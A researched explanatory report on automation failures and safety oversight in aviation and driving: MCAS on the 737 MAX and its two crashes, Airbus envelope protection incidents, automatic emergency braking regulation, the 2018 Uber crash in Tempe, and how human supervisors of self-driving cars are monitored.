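The angle of attack is the angle between an aircraft's wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. US rules do not allow the controls to become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall, because a pilot could then pull the aircraft into one too easily. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack.

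Boeing added MCAS to make the MAX handle like its predecessor. According to Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, this also avoided the simulator training that pilots would have needed before flying the MAX if it had handled very differently. MCAS was a handling aid for a rare situation and operated only with the flaps retracted and the autopilot off.

### How it moved the tail

MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also move it, using a switch on the control wheel, to "trim" the aircraft so that it holds its attitude without pressure on the control column. If the stabilizer is trimmed too far nose-down, the pilots have to pull on the column to keep the nose up, and beyond some point pulling is not enough.

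The original version worked in four steps:

1. One of the aircraft's two flight-control computers ran MCAS on each flight. It read the angle-of-attack sensor on its own side and ignored the other one.
2. If the reading exceeded a threshold that depended on speed, MCAS moved the stabilizer in the nose-down direction at about 0.27 degrees per second, up to a limit.
3. Once the reading fell, MCAS returned the stabilizer to where it had started.
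4. If a pilot used the trim switch, MCAS stopped. If the reading was still high five seconds later, it issued a new command.

The fourth step was safe only if pilots restored the trim completely each time, because each new command added to whatever trim they had not reversed.

Boeing first limited each command to 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that MCAS needed more movement at low speeds, and Boeing raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. The stabilizer could move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction:

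| | Limit of 0.6° | Limit of 2.5° |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of a full command | 2.2 s | 9.3 s |
| Uncorrected commands needed to reach the stop | 7 | 2 |

### Lion Air flight 610

The day before the accident, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor because of earlier faults. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company had calibrated it wrongly. Tests after the accident showed that a proper installation check would have exposed the error, but the engineer had not recorded the values from his check.

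The MAX was supposed to display the message "AOA DISAGREE" when its two sensors differed. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen.

The crew who flew the aircraft to Jakarta that evening encountered the same fault that later caused the crash. MCAS activated 12 times over 3 minutes and 40 seconds before the captain turned off the stabilizer's electric motor with two cutout switches. The crew continued the flight, trimming with a hand wheel. In the maintenance log, the captain reported disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings but left out the stall warning, the stabilizer movements and his use of the cutout switches. Engineers worked on the air-pressure system and returned the aircraft to service.

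The next morning, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the nosewheel left the runway. Alerts for disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings followed within 40 seconds. When the flaps retracted about two minutes after lift-off, MCAS ran for ten seconds and reduced the trim setting from 6.1 to 3.8 units. A lower setting means more nose-down trim.

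The pilots' trim switch moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did. The flight recorder shows that MCAS reduced the trim by 1.5 units in six seconds, and the captain later needed eight seconds to reverse that change. Fully correcting the first activation would have taken him about 12 seconds, but he held the switch for five.

The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS, though they had no way of knowing that. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated 21 times in a little over five minutes, and the crew trimmed back each time. The recorded activations totaled about 96 seconds and the crew's corrections about 122 seconds, roughly enough to compensate for their slower trim switch.

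Meanwhile, the first officer looked for the unreliable-airspeed checklist and then worked through it. One step required the aircraft to be in trim and stable, which MCAS prevented. The first officer also asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, but the controller's screen showed the altitude sent by the aircraft's own transponder. The crew had reported a flight-control problem without declaring an emergency, and the controller gave them eight heading changes.

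The captain then handed over control without mentioning how much he had been trimming. The last minute of the recording went as follows:

| Seconds before the end | Event | Trim setting | First officer's pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | The first officer says, "I have control" | About 5.4 | |
| 54 | MCAS activates for 8 s | 3.4 | |
| 46 | The first officer trims for 1 s | 3.5 | |
| 39 | MCAS activates for 3 s; the first officer trims for 1 s | 2.9 | 65 lb |
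| 35 | The first officer trims for 4 s | 3.4 | |
| 27 | MCAS activates for 8 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 18 | The first officer trims for 2 s | 1.3 | |
| 11 | MCAS activates for 4 s | 0.3 | 93 lb |
| 8 | The first officer trims for 2 s; the aircraft is falling at over 10,000 ft per minute | | |
| 3 | The ground-proximity system announces "Terrain, terrain" | | |

In that minute, MCAS ran for 23 seconds before its final activation, and the first officer trimmed for 10 seconds. He pulled on the column with up to 103 lb of force, well above the 75 lb that US rules set as the most a pilot should have to apply, even briefly. The Indonesian investigators noted that his training records showed he had earlier had difficulty handling aircraft.

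### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

By March 2019, pilots had been able to read about the fault for four months. After the Lion Air accident, an emergency FAA directive instructed crews to use the cutout switches if a false angle-of-attack reading caused nose-down trim, and to leave them in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but they first had to get the aircraft back in trim.

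The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the sequence, drawing on the preliminary accident report. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. The captain's stick shaker started, the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and a general caution light came on. Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for nine seconds, and the captain corrected only part of this movement. MCAS activated again five seconds later. He fully corrected the new movement but not what remained of the first.

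The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. This stopped MCAS but also disconnected the pilots' electric trim while the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that someone had turned the switches back on. MCAS activated five seconds later, and the nose dropped.

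Investigators disagree about how much factors other than MCAS contributed. The Ethiopian final report, published in December 2022, gives the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause. The NTSB objected that the report omitted evidence that the sensor had failed because something, most likely a bird, had knocked off its vane. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, complained in comments reproduced in a forum thread, *Official Report*, that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's actions before MCAS first activated.

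### Why the override was hard to find

A 737 crew could stop unwanted stabilizer movement by following the "runaway stabilizer" checklist, which includes the cutout switches. The Lion Air crew never reached that checklist, for several reasons that the National Transportation Safety Committee describes:

- A typical runaway is continuous. MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts, and stopped whenever a pilot used the trim switch.
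- On other 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts electric nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this feature while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to lower the nose while the pilot was pulling.
- The trim wheels beside the pilots turn noisily when the stabilizer moves, but the stick shaker may have drowned out the sound.
- The manuals and training did not mention MCAS.

A brief trim input seemed to solve the problem because it stopped the movement and eased the force on the column, but it also restarted the five-second timer. The investigators point out that a crew that stopped using the electric trim switch would have stopped resetting MCAS, though no crew could have worked this out without knowing the system existed.

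### The assumption that pilots would react in seconds

Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a major failure, on a scale of minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. That rating did not require the most rigorous analysis. Boeing reasoned that pilots would notice the movement, hold the nose up with the column and trim away the force. It expected the cutout switches to be available but not necessary.

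This rating made it acceptable to use a single sensor. A major failure is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a hazardous one only once in 10 million. The Indonesian investigators estimated, from a single failure, that sensors on the MAX failed about once in a million hours, which is acceptable for a major failure but not for a hazardous one. Boeing's records show 25 stick-shaker activations around take-off in 240 million hours of 737 flying, mostly due to sensor failures. That is about one in 10 million hours, which is close to the limit for a hazardous failure but about 100 times the limit of one in a billion hours for a failure that can destroy an airliner. The decision to use a single sensor therefore depended mainly on how well Boeing expected pilots to cope.

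FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would start to respond within three seconds of recognising a problem. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would have moved the stabilizer by 0.81 degrees in that time. Boeing's assumption was fairly accurate about how quickly pilots would first react, but badly wrong about the full correction. The Lion Air captain pulled on the column less than two seconds after the first activation began, but did not use the trim switch until MCAS had finished its ten-second command. The crew the evening before also reacted within two to three seconds, but then took more than three and a half minutes to find the cutout switches.

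During development, Boeing's pilots and engineers had also discussed repeated activations. They judged these no worse than a single activation because they assumed pilots would restore the trim each time.

### What the simulator tests left out

To test its assumptions, Boeing moved the stabilizer in a flight simulator the way MCAS would and watched how pilots responded. According to the NTSB, Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause this movement on a real flight. The test pilots therefore felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheels turn, but the column did not shake and they received no airspeed or altitude alerts. The accident crews had to recognize the same movement amid those warnings.

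The two investigations differ on whether pilots tested the larger limit. The Indonesian report says that Boeing never simulated the full 2.5-degree movement. The NTSB writes that after Boeing expanded MCAS at low speeds, pilots reassessed it in the simulator and Boeing kept the same rating. Either way, the tests did not include the alerts.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, accounting for all the alerts that pilots might face at once, and manufacturers to do the same for other airliners. It also asked for better ways to test how pilots respond, and for cockpit systems that show which problem needs attention first. The NTSB compared the accidents with the loss of an Air France Airbus A330 in 2009, when a succession of failure messages did not help the crew identify the underlying problem, blocked airspeed probes.

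### Boeing's and the FAA's account

Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions for flight controls on all its aircraft, and that these assumptions followed FAA guidance. The Indonesian investigators agree that they were standard in the industry. This is evidence that Boeing followed normal practice in making them, and it adds to the NTSB's concern that other aircraft might have the same weakness.

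In 2016, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA accepted. Boeing argued that MCAS worked automatically in the background, that crews should not encounter it in normal flying, and that existing procedures covered any failure. The argument has some merit, since a manual that describes every background function would be hard to use. However, the crew on the evening before the Lion Air accident went through 12 MCAS activations before finding the right procedure, and knowing about MCAS would probably have helped them find it sooner.

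The increase in the stabilizer limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees exposed a failure of oversight. Boeing briefed the FAA's flight-test staff and updated one system description, but did not update the stabilizer's safety assessment. The Indonesian investigators concluded that the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the larger limit. The Daily Herald reported that when the NTSB published its recommendations, the FAA said it would review them and Boeing said it would cooperate.

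### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months while Boeing changed the software, the alerts and the training:

| Change | Weakness it removes |
|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree | One faulty sensor could trigger it |
| MCAS activates only once each time the angle becomes too high | A lasting false reading could trigger it again after every correction |
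| Pilots can always counter its command by pulling on the column alone | Its commands could add up to more than the pilots could hold |
| The "AOA DISAGREE" alert works on every aircraft, and manuals and training cover MCAS | Crews and engineers had little to tell them what had failed |

The first change alone would probably have prevented both accidents, because the sensor readings differed by 21 degrees in one and 59 degrees in the other. With only two sensors, the computer cannot determine which one is wrong, so it turns MCAS off. This follows the rule that protection must first do no harm, and little protection is lost because the aircraft rarely needs MCAS.

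The second and third changes protect against errors that the comparison cannot detect, such as two sensors that are wrong by the same amount. A crew would then face one unwanted movement, which they could counter with the column. None of the changes in the table stops a faulty sensor from setting off the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude alerts. A crew could still have to diagnose a confusing failure, but without MCAS acting against their inputs.

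### Airbus protections and Qantas flight 72

Airbus gives its flight-control computers more authority. The pilot's sidestick sends signals to the computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers limit the aircraft's angle of attack, its pitch and bank, and the forces on its structure. A pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets the largest angle of attack the computers allow. The aircraft loses these protections only in certain failures, or if the crew switches off equipment the protections depend on.

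This prevents a frightened or confused pilot from stalling the aircraft. But if the computers wrongly calculate that a stall is near, the pilot cannot simply override them. Airbus therefore uses three sources of angle-of-attack data, so that two correct readings can outvote a false one.

On 7 October 2008, this arrangement failed on an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), the aircraft was at 37,000 ft when one of its three data units began sending brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the flight-control computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by commanding the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. FlightGlobal reported that the command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone without a fastened seat belt against the ceiling. A second, milder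 command followed nearly three minutes later.

The computers had a filter that responded to such a spike by using an earlier value for 1.2 seconds before accepting new data. flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes the ATSB's finding that this generally worked well but could not handle several spikes from one unit spaced 1.2 seconds apart. If a second spike arrived just as the filter began to accept data again, the false value got through even though the other two units were working correctly.

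Airbus redesigned the filter. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the ATSB's finding that this was the only such event in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. The Indonesian investigators estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the time of the Lion Air accident. We can't compare the rates precisely from one event in each fleet, but the Airbus failure required an unusual pattern of errors, while a single bad sensor could wrongly trigger MCAS.

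The effect of each false command also depended on how long it lasted. The Qantas pilots could not have reacted usefully within two seconds, regardless of their authority, but the aircraft then became controllable again. The MAX crews could interrupt every command, but the next one came five seconds later.

### The JetBlue A320 in October 2025

A JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 ft on 30 October 2025. According to the NTSB's account, reproduced in NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), the aircraft lost only about 100 ft, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

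Nothing investigators have published shows that this was a failure of envelope protection. The nose dropped for four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to preliminary information in the BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*. The drop probably happened as control passed between two of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers, which move control surfaces on the tail and wings. A service report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* shows that JetBlue identified the second of these computers as faulty and replaced it.

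In a preliminary assessment, Airbus found a concern with the design of the computers' software, which the NTSB describes as a possible contributing factor. Airbus alerted operators on 28 November 2025, and European and US regulators made its instructions compulsory the same day. According to AeroInside, the European directive required operators to modify affected aircraft and prohibited them from later installing an affected computer on those aircraft. The NTSB describes the investigation as ongoing and does not give a final cause.

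## Automatic braking and the supervised self-driving car

Most new cars now have automatic emergency braking, which can save a driver who is looking elsewhere. It can also act on a wrong sensor reading, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. In a supervised self-driving car, software drives while the person in the driver's seat watches for its mistakes.

### How the car decides when to brake

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted a rule in May 2024 requiring automatic braking on new light vehicles. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) describes three functions. Forward-collision warning measures the distance and speed of an obstacle ahead and alerts the driver if a collision may be imminent. The car then applies the brakes if the driver does not respond, or adds braking force if the driver brakes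 too weakly.

The usual measure of urgency is time to collision. A car that closes on an obstacle at speed v and can slow down at rate a must begin full braking before its time to collision falls below v/2a to avoid contact. The table applies this formula to a stationary obstacle on a dry road, assuming that a careful driver brakes at 3 m/s² and the automatic system at 8 m/s². The last column assumes that the car swerves 2 m to the side with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s².

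| Speed | Careful driver starts braking | Last moment for full braking | Last moment for a swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 2.3 s | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |
| 80 km/h | 3.7 s | 1.4 s | 0.9 s |
| 100 km/h | 4.6 s | 1.7 s | 0.9 s |

Automatic braking starts well after a careful driver would have begun to slow down, because starting that early would make it intervene in ordinary driving several times a day. Even the late threshold can cause unnecessary braking at high speed. At 100 km/h, the car has to brake 0.8 s before a swerve becomes impossible, so it may brake when the driver has seen the obstacle and is about to change lanes.

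Like tau in TCAS II, time to collision works poorly when the closing speed is low. Suppose two cars are both doing 80 km/h with a 12 m gap, and the front car brakes at 4.9 m/s². If the rear car can brake at 8 m/s², it has to start within about 1.4 s to avoid a collision, but for the first few tenths of a second the measured time to collision still looks safe.

### Why cars brake for nothing

Needless braking can come from a false detection, such as a radar echo from a steel plate, or from a wrong forecast. The system may predict a collision when the car ahead is slowing to turn off, or when a pedestrian walks towards the kerb and stops there. Toyota told NHTSA that designers can allow for curves and parked cars but cannot predict what the driver ahead intends. Volkswagen made a similar argument about pedestrians who change their path.

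The main danger of needless braking is to the car behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the front one brakes at 8 m/s² for one second. If the following driver takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 13 m. That is harmless if the driver is two seconds (60 m) behind, but leaves less than 2 m if the driver is half a second (15 m) behind. If the front car braked all the way to a stop, even the driver at 60 m would hit it.

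### Rear-end crashes fell by half

The largest recent field study is PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). PARTS is a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, run by the non-profit MITRE Corporation, which also did the analysis. Nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE matched these records with police reports from 16 states and found 7.7 million vehicles that had been in crashes, 2.1 million of them in crashes relevant to the equipment.

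The police reports do not show how far each car had travelled, so the researchers used how often another vehicle hit it from behind as a measure of exposure. A car's own automatic braking should have little effect on this. For cars with and without automatic braking, they compared this measure with how often the cars hit a vehicle in front. They also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and the type of vehicle.

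| Front-to-rear crashes | Reduction with automatic braking | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| Serious injury or death | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |

Automatic braking has also improved. It reduced all front-to-rear crashes by 45.5% in model years 2015–2017 and by 51.6% in 2021–2023. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), an earlier report on the same data, found that it worked better on lighter vehicles.

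Protection for people outside the car was much weaker. Pedestrian automatic braking reduced injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists by 8.5%. In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, had estimated that it reduced pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%. Darkness may be part of the problem, since 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

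The narrow confidence intervals account only for chance, and needless braking could also bias the estimate. If automatic braking makes a car more likely to be hit from behind, it increases the number of control crashes and makes the technology look more effective than it is. The bias is probably small. If equipped cars were 5% more likely to be hit from behind, the true reduction would be about 46.6% instead of 49.1%. PARTS also cites a separate comparison based on miles travelled that supports its choice of control crashes.

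The data show whether a car was built with automatic braking, but not whether the system was on when the car crashed. If a tenth of drivers had switched it off, and they were otherwise like the rest, the system, when on, would have prevented about 55% of these crashes. Every car with automatic braking also had forward-collision warning, so the study cannot separate the benefit of the warning from that of the braking.

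### What FMVSS 127 requires

NHTSA estimates that its rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. Twenty carmakers had already promised in 2016 to fit automatic braking voluntarily, but that promise covered only low-speed systems, and most deaths and injuries occur above 40 km/h.

The rule sets four kinds of requirement:

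- Warning and braking must operate between 10 and 145 km/h (6 and 90 mph) for a vehicle ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h (6 and 45 mph) for a pedestrian.
- In track tests at up to 100 km/h (62 mph), the car must stop without touching the vehicle ahead. It must also avoid a pedestrian dummy, in daylight and in darkness.
- The car must pass two false-activation tests.
- It must tell the driver when a fault or a blocked sensor reduces its performance below the standard.

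In the first false-activation test in the US federal regulations (eCFR), the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers trenches during roadworks. In the second, it drives between two parked vehicles. The car fails if it brakes harder than the driver has asked for by at least a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. These tests don't measure how often a car will brake needlessly in ordinary traffic.

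FMVSS 127 also forbids a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off. F-16 pilots can switch off their automatic recovery system, which is why its designers put avoiding nuisance activations ahead of preventing crashes. Car designers can worry less about drivers disabling automatic braking, but a driver whose system is badly tuned has no simple way to turn it off.

### The dispute over earlier braking

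After carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider, the agency published a second document under the same title in November 2024, which made small changes and rejected the main requests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, had argued that a ban on any contact would force cars to brake earlier and therefore more often unnecessarily. Its simulations suggested that in one test, where a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the car would have to respond within 0.35 s, faster than the driver of a following car could.

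NHTSA replied that the carmakers had shown what might happen after a needless stop but not that such stops would become more common. It acknowledged that it could not estimate their frequency either, and its cost-benefit analysis assumed that the present rate would continue. Since the estimated benefits were 17 to 21 times the costs, the agency thought extra rear-end crashes were unlikely to make the costs exceed the benefits. It also said it could deal with badly tuned systems through recalls, as it had before.

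Toyota and Volkswagen proposed a compromise that would allow contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA calculated that this would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate ones, three more serious ones and one more death among pedestrians each year. The compromise would also do little to prevent needless braking. If a car brakes at 8 m/s², being allowed to reach the obstacle at 10 km/h instead of having to stop before it shortens the braking distance by only about half a metre, whatever the initial speed. A car travelling at 50 km/h could therefore start braking only about 0.03 s later.

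Half a metre would help more with the carmakers' other complaint, that a car must pass every test run. The Alliance said that changes in temperature and road surface can alter stopping distances by 2.5 to 3 m. In NHTSA's 2023 tests, one car hit a braking vehicle in three of five runs, at about 5 km/h or less, and avoided contact in all its other runs. Under the compromise, it would have passed those three runs.

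### The deadline

FMVSS 127 is due to apply to most new vehicles from 1 September 2029. The Alliance challenged it in court in January 2025. Harris, Cheatum and Brown reported in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that the case had been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviewed the rule.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline from 2029 to 1 September 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a new one, although the title of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* suggests that the change is final. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that the cars still struggled to avoid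 contact at high speed and in low light.

This is a change from 2024, when the agency pointed to rapid progress. IIHS had found that the share of tested vehicles that always avoided a stationary target at 70 km/h rose from 10% to 56% in one model year. The agency is now also asking for data on needless braking, which neither side had in the earlier dispute.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay to the automatic braking rule unnecessary, and especially puzzling because the government is also speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking. The delay would affect how well new systems must work at high speed and at night, but it would not remove the systems that cars already have. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports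 that all 20 carmakers have now met their voluntary commitment on automatic braking, including for heavier pickups and vans.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

A self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with one person in the driver's seat to supervise it. The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph.

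| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected an object and classified it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Changed the classification to "other" and treated the object as stationary |
| 4.2 | Changed it back to a vehicle |
| 3.8–2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified the object as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Treated it as an unknown object partly in the car's path and planned to steer around it |
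| 1.2 | Classified it as a bicycle fully in the car's path, and began a one-second suppression of braking |
| 0.2 | Ended the suppression, sounded an alarm and began to slow the car |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and started a new prediction, so it never detected that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

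Uber's engineers had added the one-second suppression because the software was prone to false alarms, and hard braking for a danger that did not exist could itself cause a crash. During that second, the system was supposed to check the danger while the supervisor had a chance to take over.

The suppression made the crash much worse but was not its only cause. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 m from Herzberg. Braking immediately at 7 m/s², the most Uber's software allowed, would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph instead of 39 mph and given her slightly longer to get clear. To stop short of her, the car would have had to start braking about 0.2 s earlier. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, the car was about 50 m away and could have stopped in 28 m. The unstable classifications delayed the software's response until the car could no longer stop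 in time.

Each safeguard depended on another that was not working:

- Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its software was driving, so that the two systems would not conflict. This left the software and the supervisor as the only protection.
- The software held back its braking for a second and relied on the supervisor to act if the danger was real.
- The supervisor received no alarm until the second was over. Until then, the design relied on her having seen the danger herself.
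- The supervisor was looking down at a phone, and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB linked such inattention to automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works.

Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB named the supervisor's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one several months before the crash.

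### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Self-driving cars can also keep enough distance that an emergency rarely arises. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, three researchers connected with the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) describes it as a provable safety envelope. The software may drive in any way that obeys limits on the car's position and speed relative to other cars, and cars that all obey the limits will never collide.

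The rule for following another car assumes the worst plausible case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car keeps accelerating throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately. The minimum safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, b_r is the braking it can be relied on to apply, and b_f is the hardest braking by the front car.

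Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond and may accelerate at 3 m/s² in that time, so it covers 15.4 m and reaches 31.5 m/s. It then brakes at 4 m/s² and needs another 124 m to stop. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 56.3 m. The gap must therefore be 15.4 + 124 − 56.3, or about 83 m.

This is 2.8 s of travel, more than the two-second gap that driving instructors often teach. At 10 m/s, the same assumptions give about 16 m, or 1.6 s. A fixed two-second gap is therefore too short at high speed and longer than necessary in town.

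The obvious objection is that the answer depends heavily on the assumed braking rates:

| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 83 m |
| Both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 21 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 42 m |
| Front car brakes at only 6 m/s² | 64 m |
| Slippery road: rear car brakes at 2 m/s², front car at 4 m/s² | 151 m |

Other drivers would also tend to move into the gap ahead of a car that always kept 83 m. If every car in a lane kept that distance, the lane would carry about 1,200 cars an hour, compared with about 1,700 with two-second gaps. Designers therefore have a commercial reason to choose optimistic numbers.

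Defenders of the method can reply that every following distance involves such assumptions, and that a formula at least makes them visible. A regulator can set the braking rates, and an investigator can check after a crash whether the car kept the distance those rates required. This is a good answer about braking, but someone still has to decide how rare a braking failure the rates should cover.

The second objection, that the proof assumes correct perception, is harder to answer. In Tempe, the software did not place Herzberg fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. A safety rule using the same information would have detected no violation for most of the preceding four seconds.

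A separate obstacle detector like the one Bansal and colleagues use would reduce this risk. It does not classify what it detects, so changes in an object's label would not affect it. But their proof does not cover someone who walks into the car's path, as Herzberg did.

### Checking that the supervisor is watching

Supervised self-driving cars monitor their drivers mainly with steering wheel sensors that detect a hand on the wheel and a camera that tracks where the driver is looking. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives increasingly urgent warnings. Either check can miss inattention, because a driver with a hand on the wheel may be looking away from the road, and one who is looking ahead may be thinking about something else.

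Attention warnings also take time to work. If a camera system warns a driver 3 s after they look away, and the driver takes another 1.5 s to respond, a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 135 m in that time. The warnings can shorten long lapses, but they come too late if the driver looks away just before a hazard that needs a quick response.

Several US investigations concern cars whose drivers were supposed to be supervising:

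- Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the attention warnings in Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because crashes had continued in cars that had received it.
- In January 2025, NHTSA expanded its investigation of Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while a camera monitors them. In two crashes in 2024, Fords using the system hit stationary cars at night, killing three people.
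- In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the company's supervised Full Self-Driving software had broken traffic laws, including by running red lights.

The Ford case resembles the Tempe case. NHTSA found that Ford's system was designed not to respond to stationary objects when the car was traveling at 62 mph or faster, to avoid braking for false detections at long range. At those speeds, the driver was the main protection against hitting a stopped car, and driver monitoring was supposed to keep the driver attentive.

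Opening an investigation does not establish a defect. Crash reports alone cannot show how well driver monitoring works, because they leave out how many miles were driven with each system and how often a warning brought a driver's attention back in time. Crashes after a recall show only that stronger warnings do not prevent every lapse.

The PARTS study provides indirect evidence about warnings. Cars that only warned drivers when they drifted out of their lane did not have significantly fewer crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. Cars that also steered back had 5.3% fewer such crashes, and 9.2% fewer that caused moderate or worse injuries. These drivers were driving the cars themselves, so the result may not carry over to supervisors. But supervisors have more to do after a warning, because they first have to understand what the software is doing.

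### Koopman's proposal to measure supervisors

A driver-monitoring camera measures whether supervisors look attentive. Koopman (2022), in *Human-Supervised Autonomous Systems Performance and Safety Monitoring Methods and Apparatus*, proposes to measure whether they keep the car safe. The document is a patent application from the company Edge Case Research, and it cites the crash in Arizona as an example of what can happen when supervision fails. It surrounds the car with three nested envelopes:

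| Envelope | When another object crosses it | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Inner | The software has let the car get too close, for example under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Logs the event, warns the supervisor and may brake |
| Middle | The supervisor should already have intervened | Logs a supervisor failure, flashes a red light and sounds a buzzer |
| Outer | The middle envelope is about 0.25 s away | Logs a possible near miss without an alarm |

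The middle envelope is larger than the inner one because people respond more slowly than software. Koopman points out that ordinary collision warnings assume the driver is already controlling the car. A supervisor may first have to notice that the software has failed, understand the situation and put both hands on the wheel. Supervisors also tend to brake more gently than a machine.

The response to crossing an envelope can be mild. A car that is one metre too close to the car in front will crash only if that car brakes hard before the gap has recovered, which is unlikely. Koopman therefore suggests moderate braking if it can restore the inner envelope within half a second, and full braking only if it cannot.

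The log would help engineers separate three kinds of failure. If an object crosses the middle envelope while the camera reports an attentive supervisor, the camera's reading may be wrong. If the supervisor takes over when nothing has crossed even the outer envelope, the takeover may have been unnecessary, and engineers should not automatically count it as a software failure. If the car comes close to the middle envelope and the perception system also shows signs of error, both the software and the supervisor may have had trouble detecting the danger.

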